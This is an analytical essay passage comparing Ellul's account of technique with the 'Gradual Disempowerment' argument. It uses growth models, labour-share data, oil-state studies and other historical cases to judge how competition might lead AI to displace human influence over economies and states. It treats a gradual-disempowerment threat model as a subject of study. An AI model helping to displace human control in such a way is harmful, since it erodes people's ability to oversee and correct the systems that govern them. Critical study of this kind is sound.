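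Weitzman's limit also appears inside a single company. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person to respond. Employees have reacted by building tools to monitor the agents, which fits Ellul's view that problems caused by technique lead to more technique.

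Whether all this makes AI progress speed up depends on which of the two factors in Bloom and colleagues' equation changes faster. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it can do. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down, and the time between doublings grows from twelve months to eighteen and then twenty-seven. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the time shrinks from twelve months to nine and then to less than seven. Ellul's law of geometric progression describes the case in between, where each doubling takes twice as much research as the last and the time stays at twelve months.

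Outsiders cannot yet tell which case applies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually broad access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

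Even a fast loop of this kind would need computing power, which companies buy and allocate. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down, and some legislators want to ban self-improving AI. So the loop could run with very little human research and still depend on whether people decide to pay for it.

### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, released another about four hours later the same day, according to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news report. The conjecture concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers by the same formula as the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants efficiently.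 The proofs establish that for permanents the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

This case closely fits Ellul's claim that whoever attacks a problem will solve it once conditions are ripe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, since both proofs compress the calculation in some way and finish with diagonalization, a very old type of argument. But neither proof is a copy of the other. Anthropic's gives a stronger bound on the number of steps, and 张 reports that the two differ at some of the key stages.

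The four hours are weaker evidence than they seem because they separate the announcements rather than the discoveries, and a company that already has a result has good reason to publish as soon as a rival does. Other major results from the same weeks each came from a single company. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and OpenAI settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices must grow with their size. The OpenAI result does illustrate accumulation, since it combined two proofs that were both needed to answer the question. Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI showed in October that a certain rate of growth is enough, and proved in November that no lower rate will do.

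It is less clear what had accumulated before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Mathematicians had spent years on geometric complexity theory, a research programme aimed at a closely related question, but neither proof uses it. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom 张 quotes, said the advance went far beyond the methods mathematicians had. So specialists do not seem to have been one small step away from solving the problem. The decisive improvements had happened in AI, and the companies then applied them to mathematics. Of Ellul's explanations, the transfer of a technique from one field to another fits this case best.

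### Results that nobody understands

Ellul exaggerated when he described people choosing between methods as devices for recording effects and results. The description is closer to the truth for some people who now produce methods, because they can pass on a result without understanding the problem it solves. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems without the authors needing to understand the problem or the field.

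This was a worry about what might happen, but using AI does not force anyone into that role. Aaronson describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that solved a decades-old problem about the fastest way to connect the points of a network at the lowest total cost. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI. They also checked the argument carefully and worked to make it simpler and clearer, which takes a good deal of understanding.

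Submissions to the conference closely follow Weitzman's model. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years. For 2027, its 99-member committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and STOC's public list shows 1,665, even though no author could submit more than five. Computers can now do part of the work by checking many proofs for errors, including both proofs of VP ≠ VNP, but the committee must still decide which correct results deserve a place on the programme.

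The committee responded by requiring human authors to show that they understand their papers. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, even if its theorem is correct and important. A company that rejected a profitable AI-designed product because nobody could explain it would risk losing customers to a competitor willing to sell such a product.

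## How competition selects AI over people

Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly from situations in which cautious people and companies lose out to less careful ones. They describe several pressures that lead people to hand work and decisions to AI, six of which concern competition or the disadvantages of holding out. Governments could remove some of these pressures fairly easily, and some don't harm everyone who resists.

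### Six pressures

Competition between companies is the most familiar kind. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions than managers about investment, supplies and the use of resources. Suppose two wholesalers sell fresh fruit. One lets an AI system reorder stock every hour, and the other has a buyer approve each order at the end of the day. The second wholesaler will run short on busy days and throw away more fruit on quiet ones, and its customers will gradually move to the first.

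This assumes that the buyer adds nothing but delay. If the system occasionally places a very large order by mistake, a buyer who catches the error may be worth far more than her salary, and the wholesaler that kept her will do better. The pressure to drop human oversight therefore depends on how often the checks catch something expensive, which should happen less often as AI improves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of competitive automation, also cites research by Bastani and Cachon showing that effective oversight gets harder as AI improves, so checks may become more costly for companies as well as less useful.

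A company that refuses to automate can also lose trading partners. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they can complete trades faster. A company with human negotiators would then lose business even if its products were just as good.

AI is easy to copy, which adds to the advantage of the companies that use it. A law firm can't put one brilliant partner in ten offices, but a firm that relies on AI can run the same system in all ten for the price of the computing power. Investors gain by backing businesses that can expand this way, and businesses that depend on people find it harder to raise money. But if the developer sells the same system to every law firm, most of the benefit may go to clients as lower fees, and no firm pulls ahead.

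Governments contribute by regulating and taxing human work more heavily than AI. Employers of people have to respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions. Suppose an employee earns $50,000 and costs the employer another $10,000 in contributions, while an AI system does the same work for $55,000. The employer saves $5,000 by switching, although the AI would be more expensive without the contributions. In Ellul's account a method wins because it is more efficient, but here the AI wins because of tax rules, and a legislature could reverse the result by changing them. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum". That was too strong, since the European Union's AI Act had entered into force the previous August, but the act did not impose anything like a payroll tax on AI.

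Anticipatory disinvestment happens when students and employers save time and money by not investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A student who trains as a translator anyway may end up with a skill that nobody pays for. But if AI improves more slowly than people expected, she will do very well because so few others trained. So people who resist this pressure do not reliably lose out, and a shortage of translators gives new students a reason to resist.

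States also compete, and those that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose power relative to those that give more of this work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues think moving first is especially advantageous in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states compete because no central authority protects them and they cannot count on help from others. A peaceful country may therefore adopt military AI only because it cannot be sure what its neighbour will do, and its neighbour may then do the same.

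The sixth pressure, network effects, acts on individuals. A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful, or harder to do without, as more people use it. If friends, employers and entertainers all come to communicate through AI systems, a person who avoids those systems will miss a growing part of social life. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible end point to the legal system, which most people can deal with only through a lawyer. A person who refuses loses almost nothing at first, but loses more as others accept. A large enough group of people who refuse together can keep that loss small for one another, at least in their dealings within the group, whereas an individual company has no such protection against a rival with lower costs.

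### Ellul's dilemma

In their summary, Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Ellul described this dilemma for a single person seventy years earlier. Someone who keeps to traditional means faces "a power against which there is no efficacious defense", while someone who accepts technique wins only by "submitting irreparably to technical slavery".

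These passages match more closely than any others in the two works. In both, people who hold out fail because others do not. The resemblance is even stronger when Kulveit and colleagues discuss whole countries. They warn that some countries might give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their institutions in line with human values. The most powerful economies might then belong to the states whose people have the least influence. A country would face the dilemma Ellul describes for the individual. It could stay free but become weak, or become strong while its people lose control of it.

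The two works differ on who is harmed by winning. In Ellul's account, the winner loses his own freedom, so he has at least one reason to hesitate. In the AI argument, the first losses often fall on other people. An owner who replaces her staff with AI makes more money, while the staff lose their influence. She loses her own influence only later, if competition forces her to hand over her decisions as well. This makes the process in the AI argument harder to escape in one way, because the people who make the early decisions have little reason to regret them.

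"Displaced" is also vague. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a broad survey of AI's economic effects, notes that established firms that fail to adapt "may lose market share or disappear entirely", which are very different outcomes. By Ellul's standard, a bakery that makes bread by hand for 1% of the market has been defeated, but the baker may earn a good living and have no wish to change. For the argument about human influence, market share matters more than survival, because a thousand contented bakers who share 1% of the market have almost no say in how the food industry develops.

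### What selection requires

Neither Ellul nor Kulveit and colleagues list the conditions under which those who hold out must lose. Competitive selection needs four things:

- Competitors do things differently, for example because some use AI and others do not.
- The difference affects how well they do.
- The more successful practice spreads, either because others copy it or because its users grow and survive while others shrink.
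- No rule makes everyone follow the same practice.

The last condition explains why the steamboat law worked. The others are easier to overlook.

For the second, it matters which competitors are being compared. If the fruit wholesalers had a third rival that used no AI, and that company failed, this would show that a human buyer with AI beats a human buyer alone. It would not show that AI alone beats a human buyer with AI, which is the result that would push people out. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites studies that found large productivity gains from AI and faster adoption under competitive pressure. These findings are good evidence that companies gain by using AI, but they do not establish that companies gain by removing the people who work with it.

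*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Some members of these teams may rely on the assistant so heavily that they form a distorted picture of reality or make value judgments that are not really their own. If the teams are still faster or more capable than people working without AI, they will win. Competition could therefore reduce human influence over important work, and move that work away from human values, before it reduces the number of human jobs.

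The third condition covers two easily confused processes. Users of a practice can grow faster than others, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind, or others can copy the practice. Copying requires a decision, and managers can refuse, misunderstand why a rival succeeded, or copy the wrong part of what it did. For example, a company might dismiss half its staff because a competitor did so and prospered, when the competitor actually prospered because of a better product.

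### How fast selection works

Even when all four conditions hold, selection can be very slow. Suppose AI-run companies start with 1% of a market and conventional companies have the rest. The AI-run companies' continuously compounded growth rate is higher by a constant *s* per year. The ratio of their share to the conventional share starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^(*st*) over *t* years. For AI-run companies to reach 99% of the market, the ratio must reach 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99, or 9,801, times its starting value. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the change takes about 9.2/*s* years.

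If *s* is 2%, that is 460 years. If it is 20%, it is 46 years.

| Years since the start | Share of AI-run companies if *s* is 2% | Share if *s* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 36% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 80% |
| 46 | 2.5% | 99% |

In both columns, AI-run companies eventually displace the others. But a democracy that votes every four years would hold 115 elections in 460 years and only eleven in 46, so an argument that establishes only the direction of change is of very little help in judging whether people have time to respond.

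The conventional companies need not shrink in absolute terms. If they grow by 2% a year and the AI-run companies by 22%, the conventional ones will be about two and a half times their original size after 46 years, but with 1% of the market. This resembles relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues cite a parallel from Beren Millidge, that the English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

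Copying is the first of two changes to the example that make selection faster. Suppose *s* is only 2%, but conventional companies also convert to AI at a rate of 18% a year multiplied by the share of companies that have already converted. Conversion is rare at first and becomes common as managers see more examples. The two effects add up to 20%, so the change again takes 46 years instead of 460. Nearly all of the speed here comes from managers who decide to copy, so a law or a change in professional opinion could slow the process a great deal.

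The second is improvement in AI itself. If *s* starts at 2% and doubles every five years, AI-run companies have only 8% of the market after twenty years, but 47% after twenty-five and 99% after thirty. *s* cannot keep doubling for long, since by the thirtieth year the advantage would be 128% a year, and companies need time to build offices and power stations and find customers. Still, slow change at the beginning is weak evidence that change will stay slow.

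The current value of *s* is hard to estimate. Counting the companies that use AI would not be enough, because a company that uses AI to tidy up its emails would count the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would come closer, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads is a similar measure, though it covers one unusual company. Figures on delegation would also have to be compared with figures on growth. If the companies that delegate most grow no faster than similar companies that delegate less, competition is probably not the reason for any increase in delegation.

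### Why rivals can punish refusal

Ellul insisted that there is no defence against technique but hardly explained who defeats the people who refuse it. Two works that Kulveit and colleagues cite offer an answer.

"On Technological Determinism" (Allan Dafoe, 2015) argues that military and economic competition limits large-scale outcomes, even if people can make uncompetitive choices for a while. It also suggests that the two sides in the debate over technological determinism may each be right at a different scale. A historian who studies the early bicycle will find sportsmen, manufacturers and ordinary riders arguing over what a bicycle should be, while someone who compares whole countries over two centuries will find that nearly all of them ended up with railways, factories and modern armies. Ellul worked at the larger scale but wrote as if his conclusions also held at the smaller one.

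In Japan, "for a while" lasted more than two hundred years. From the 1630s its rulers kept out nearly all foreign trade, and this did them little harm because the sea protected them and no strong rival threatened the border. That changed when American steam-powered warships arrived in 1853. The old government fell in 1868, and its successors quickly built a conscript army and modern industry. Particular foreign governments with better ships forced this on Japan, not technology in general, and the Japanese had been free to refuse for as long as those governments could not easily reach them.

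Dafoe's mechanism also fits the finding that states adopt technology faster when rivalry among them is stronger. *Technological Change and the International System* adds evidence that changes in the distribution of power among states came before changes in how fast they adopted technology.

In "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and co-authors apply similar reasoning to how states organise themselves. "Anarchy" here is the international relations term for the absence of any government above states. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the article argues that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. It also argues that an apparently beneficial invention may make people worse off by making unequal kinds of state more competitive.

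In an imaginary case that illustrates the second claim, two neighbouring countries are about equally strong. In one, the provinces largely govern themselves, and in the other, a king controls everything from the capital. Both build railways, which carry food to hungry districts and save many lives. But the railways also let the king send troops to any rebellious province within a day. He no longer needs garrisons everywhere, so he can station more troops at the border. The freer country has to centralise or risk conquest. Nobody misused the railways, and everyone was right to welcome them, but they made the freer form of government harder to defend.

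Ellul said that no one can keep the good uses of technique and discard the bad, because of a character that all techniques share. MacInnes and co-authors give a better reason. The freer country would gladly keep the food trains and give up the troop trains, but it cannot make its neighbour do the same.

Competition between states sometimes helps people, because some technologies have made freer states more competitive than harsh ones. Whether AI would favour states that treat their people well depends on how much those states still need their people.

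Selection is also weaker among states than among companies, in that companies go bankrupt every day but very few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945. A country that falls behind usually survives, and it can copy its rivals later or live with less power. States therefore have more room to refuse than "displaced" suggests, although a government that fears invasion may not want to take that risk.

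### A race without a winner

Selection in the strict sense requires some competitors to pull ahead of others. *The AI Layoff Trap* shows that competition can push people out of work even when no competitor pulls ahead. In its model, identical companies in one industry decide at the same time how much work to automate. Each company keeps the wages it saves, but the workers it dismisses have less to spend, and the lost sales are spread across all the companies. Each company therefore has a reason to automate more than is good for the group.

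Suppose ten companies can each save $100,000 a year by replacing some of their staff. Each time one does so, the dismissed workers spend less, which reduces the industry's profits by $150,000, or $15,000 per company. A company that automates alone gains $85,000. If all ten automate, each saves $100,000 but loses $150,000, so it ends up $50,000 worse off. A company that refuses while the other nine automate loses $135,000. It does better to join them, even though all ten would have been richer if none had automated.

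In *Gradual Disempowerment*, owners may become rich while workers lose influence, but in *The AI Layoff Trap*, owners lose too. If that is right, companies would have a financial reason to support a limit that applied to all of them, so it should be easier to agree on one. But the model leaves out a lot. It has one industry and one period, so companies cannot observe and respond to their rivals. The result also depends on dismissed workers' lost income being only partly replaced, because those who find other jobs or receive government payments would keep spending.

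The model also predicts that the problem will be worst in industries with many small competitors, provided they use very capable AI, and not among dominant technology firms. In the example above, a single company that owned the whole industry would bear the entire $150,000 loss, so it would not automate to save $100,000.

That matters for the wider argument because AI may reduce competition. *AI and the Economy* argues that AI both strengthens established companies and creates openings for new ones, so it is unclear which effect will be stronger. The ease of copying AI favours large companies, and if a few of them take over most markets, the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues rely on will weaken. A dominant company could then keep people in charge without being driven out of business, much as a patent owner could shelve a better machine.

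A monopoly might still replace its staff with AI, because doing so saves wages and its owners may prefer to spend the savings on something else. When competition is weaker, the outcome depends more on what the owners want, and people outside the company have little control over that. Kulveit and colleagues could accept the objection about monopolies and still expect most people to lose influence, but they would have to say more about who holds power and less about the pressure to keep up with competitors.

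### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaves out feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes and political movements against AI. In that scenario, society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, which he finds hard to believe given history.

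Jedlička borrows an image from *War and Technology*, by the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. They decide twice, once when they create an invention and again when they adopt it. This is a good reply to Ellul's claim that people only register which method is best, but a weaker one to an argument about competition, because a country that rejects a technology may still have to deal with a neighbour that adopted it and now has better weapons.

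His criticism that Kulveit and colleagues ignore people's interpretations of AI is partly mistaken, because the 2025 argument does include expectations, though only ones that help AI take over. He illustrates the power of interpretation with an example from Robert Merton, who later wrote the introduction to Ellul's book. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Students and employers who stop investing in human skills behave like the bank's customers, since their belief that AI will take over helps it to do so.

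Jedlička is right that they could also work in the other direction. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise while employers still need them enough for a strike to hurt. In the growth example, successful resistance could lower *s* by making customers avoid companies that replaced their staff, or it could produce a rule that binds every company and stops the selection altogether. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to prevent it. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. This explains how resistance might fail, but it does not show that resistance would be weak. Without some estimate of its strength, the prediction "will eventually be displaced" is too confident.

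*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, is more optimistic about politics. It recommends a special kind of corporation, the "A-corp", to identify AI agents and hold them liable for what they do. One objection is that A-corps would accumulate resources and speed up gradual disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* replies in part that AI will become important to the economy anyway, and that the safeguards against other kinds of disempowerment will be political, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

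Voters can change the terms of competition inside their own country. They could tax AI at the same rate as human work, or require every fruit wholesaler to employ a human buyer. No wholesaler would then lose customers to a domestic rival by obeying. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures, including taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it, and a country that enforces it strictly may fall behind one that does not. Voting also protects people only as long as governments have to act on the result.

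## Whether economies and states still need people

Governments respect elections partly because they need voters to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence, the basis of implicit alignment, does more than voting to keep governments responsive to citizens, and they make a similar claim about economies. The main difference between the two arguments is that Ellul, who also thought modern society could not do without people, did not think this protected them.

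### Why a system that needs people serves them

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas bring it to the customer mostly for their own benefit, without having to care about her. They serve her because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody wants her work. In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) goes to pay for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. The two figures overlap because the first divides GDP by who earns the money and the second by who spends it. By these measures, people do most of the producing and most of the buying.

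The 60% figure is less reliable than it sounds. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share had stayed "remarkably stable" for over a century, but the economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that by 2022 it was already at its lowest since the Great Depression (quoted in Jayakumar, *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*, 2026). It has fallen further since. In the second quarter of 2026 it reached 52.8%, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that began in 1947 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). The Commerce Department uses a different measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent,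 *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

These series measure different things, so 52.8% and 60% are not directly comparable. The long decline in labour's share is still a problem for the argument, because much of it came before AI could replace many workers. Either Americans had already lost some of their influence by January 2025, or influence does not closely follow that share.

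Consumer spending, meanwhile, was about two-thirds of GDP in 2000 and has been slightly higher since, because households also spend investment income, government payments and borrowed money. A smaller labour share of income therefore doesn't automatically make consumers less important, though it may shift spending towards richer ones.

For states, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive as they came to rely on their subjects for money and soldiers. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying without being forced. A dictator who ignores elections still needs police and soldiers, who have families among the population and can refuse orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite commando unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed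 within three days. An automated force would have attacked unless somebody had designed it to refuse.

### From lost wages to lost influence

The chain that worries Kulveit and colleagues has four steps:

1. Employers replace people with AI, for the competitive reasons already described.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to wages, so most people have less to spend and companies have less reason to cater to them.
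3. The government collects less of its revenue from wages and more from the profits of AI.
4. People can no longer do much damage by striking, emigrating or refusing to pay, so a government that ignores them loses little.

In the third step, the government's revenue can grow even as workers provide a smaller share of it. Suppose a country's national income is 1,000, of which 600 goes to wages and 400 to profits, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. It collects 180 from wages and 80 from profits, so workers provide 69% of its revenue. Then AI doubles national income to 2,000 but cuts the wage share to 10%. The government now collects 60 from wages and 360 from profits. Its revenue has risen from 260 to 420, but workers provide only 14% of it.

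This government could easily afford to support everyone who lost a job. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this support would not restore the old relationship, because it would give the state economic leverage over the people it pays. A worker who falls out with an employer can look for another, but a person who lives on a state grant has only one payer.

Wages may also be a poor early indicator of whether the economy will keep needing people. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. As long as some tasks still require a person, cheap AI makes that person more productive. A surgeon can see more patients, for example, if AI does the paperwork. When only a few such tasks are left, so many people compete for them that wages collapse. The model assumes that AI will eventually do everything,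 so it is not evidence that this will happen, but it does show why a decade of rising wages would be little evidence against a later collapse.

The last step of the argument is the least secure, and pensioners are the obvious counterexample. Most of them have stopped working, they pay less tax than they used to, and armies don't recruit them. Yet pensions are the largest item of public social spending across the rich countries, and politicians who try to cut them often face a backlash. Pensioners owe this largely to their votes, a form of explicit control, which Kulveit and colleagues consider the weaker kind. They could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and would oppose cuts for their own sake. That may be true, but nobody has seen how voters fare in a country where hardly anyone works.

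### Necessary but interchangeable

Explaining how technique grows, Ellul wrote in *The Technological Society* that "human beings are, indeed, always necessary," but that anyone could do the job with the right training. Later in the book he described engineers replacing people with machines. Automatic pilots were flying aircraft, and tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards, were doing the work of clerks. He thought technique worked best where people had no responsibility, because they get tired, make mistakes and let their feelings influence them.

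These passages conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul called people necessary to technique as a whole but described their removal from single operations. In the early 1950s, an airliner on a long route might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as its pilots. Better equipment made all three jobs unnecessary, but airlines now employ far more pilots than they did then because they fly many more planes.

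That reconciliation works only if new jobs appear as fast as machines take over old ones, and Ellul gave no reason why they always should. If engineers can remove people from any operation they choose, they can also remove them from the new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think new jobs appeared after earlier inventions because each invention automated something narrow, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. In 2025 they argued that AI is likely to be able to do the more complex work too, and considered what happens when the process Ellul described, the removal of people from one operation at a time, leaves no operations for people to do.

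Ellul's remark that anyone will do explains why he took no comfort from society's need for people. If a port employs 500 dockers and could replace any one of them within a week, a docker who complains alone may lose his job. But if all 500 stop work together, the port closes, because the company cannot train 500 replacements at once. Ellul was right about the single docker but paid too little attention to the dockers' combined power, which is the kind that implicit alignment requires.

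The dockers also need to be free to stop work. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that where land was plentiful and labour scarce, landowners had a strong motive to tie peasants to their estates, and did so when the government helped. Russian serfdom was his main example. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved people to produce nearly everything they sold, yet gave them no rights. An economy's need for labour can therefore lead to coercion as easily as to good treatment. That need protects people when they can withhold their labour, a condition that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves mostly unstated.

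### Votes and welfare since 1954

The growth of voting rights and welfare helps test the two works' opposite verdicts on the seventy years between them. Both expanded a great deal. The United States passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, which finally made it possible for most black southerners to vote. Spain, Portugal and Greece became democracies in the 1970s. Public social spending in rich countries grew from roughly a tenth of GDP in 1960 to about a fifth in 2019. It seems unlikely that all this would have happened if nobody was in control.

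Some of the history fits implicit alignment well. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Britain is an earlier example. About 40% of men there could not vote before the First World War. In 1918, after years of a war that required almost everyone's help, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30.

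Other cases don't fit this pattern well. Switzerland relied on women's work throughout the twentieth century, but its male voters rejected women's suffrage by two to one in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a long petition campaign, without a mass war. Being needed may have strengthened women's campaigns for the vote, but it didn't make those campaigns unnecessary.

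Mass schooling supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. They describe it as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argues that governments expanded primary schools after violent uprisings to teach children to obey. Those governments did depend on their people, but they needed obedience, which they could get without giving people more of what they wanted.

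Politics can shape what a welfare state provides, although Ellul could say that the welfare state is itself a collection of techniques, such as insurance tables and case files, and that voters choose only who administers it. Countries with much the same technology have made very different choices. Sweden offers parents 480 days of paid leave for each child, while the United States has no national law that requires employers to offer any. Swedish and American politics, rather than efficiency, produced this difference, which matters a lot to parents.

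This doesn't disprove everything Ellul said about the period. Kulveit and colleagues judge a system by whether it gives people what they want, but Ellul suspected that technique had shaped those wants. Still, someone who read his book as a forecast in 1954 would not have expected ordinary people to gain so many rights and so much security.

### States that live on oil

Oil states are the nearest thing to an experiment on governments that do not need their people. *The Rentier State*, edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani in 1987, describes governments that rely largely on income from abroad, usually from oil, and collect little tax at home. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a small preview of government after AI. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the leading families loyal.

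*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), an early statistical study by the political scientist Michael Ross, supported this. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending weaken the demand for accountability, oil money pays for repression, and growth from oil does less than other growth to move people into skilled and specialised jobs.

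Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparisons between countries can mislead because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil. They followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic. Some estimates suggested it made them more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and found the harmful effect on democracy in the later period.

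The reply is persuasive because a government cannot buy loyalty with money that a foreign company takes home. But even if oil did have a real effect after the 1970s, it seems mainly to have helped autocrats stay in power. Norway was already a firm democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Thad Dunning went further in *Crude Democracy* (2008), arguing that oil can make democracy safer in very unequal countries, because the rich have less to fear from poor voters when the government can spend oil money instead of taxing the rich.

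Norway's example might give people in other democracies some encouragement, but oil differs from AI in two ways. First, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to teach, nurse and drive buses. Oil replaced part of its revenue, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace the workers as well. Second, governments usually own the oil under their territory, but private companies own most advanced AI, so a government that lived on AI profits might have to please those companies rather than act as it chose.

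Qatar is a harder case for both arguments. Nearly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. Its citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, have secure government jobs and free health care but little say in how the country is run. They resemble the comfortable people in the milder version of gradual disempowerment. The foreign workers cannot vote, and until 2020 most of them could not change jobs without their employer's permission. They are necessary and interchangeable, as Ellul described. The rulers treat citizens better despite needing their labour less, so need for labour alone cannot explain whom a state looks after. Citizenship, family ties and the fear of unrest at home must also matter.

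### Has control already gone?

Heystee (2023) applies Ellul's position to AI in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, arguing that people who fear AI will escape human control have failed to notice that technology did so long ago. Heystee mainly criticises Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and the Center for AI Safety, which warns of "rogue" AI. Heystee dislikes that word because it suggests a machine that opposes us, when most people willingly help technique advance, having learned at school and at work to value efficiency. The few who choose an inefficient life end up on the margins.

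Some of Heystee's criticism does not apply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared two years later. Bostrom worries about a particular system that somebody might confine or switch off, and Heystee replies that nobody can switch off a whole society's drive for efficiency. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, since their scenario has no single culprit either.

Heystee also doubts that developers can have the good parts of AI without the bad, and cites nuclear energy, which he claims could not have developed without the bomb. The history only partly supports this claim. Physicists started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test. They built it for the bomb project, but Canada later developed its own nuclear power stations without ever making a bomb.

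Heystee also claims that control has already gone. Heystee uses "out-of-control" to mean acting "counter to human interests and/or purposes", with no obvious way back. The evidence is that society pursues efficiency rather than ends people have chosen. But a system can serve people's interests without aiming at them, as the coffee trade does. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept much of Heystee's description and still deny that the system works against people. In their view, it has served people because it depended on them.

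Heystee could answer that people's purposes matter too, and that a society which trains its members to want efficiency has not let them choose. Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture shapes what people want, but argue that we can still ask whether a culture is good for them. This seems right, since child deaths fell enormously in those years and parents did not need a technical education to be glad of it.

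Losing control is also a matter of degree. Heystee admits in a footnote, following Ellul, that society's direction could still change if enough individuals took a stand. The soldiers in Moscow did something similar in 1991. If AI replaces such people, that possibility shrinks, so humans could lose more control even if Heystee is right about the present.

### American jobs in 2026

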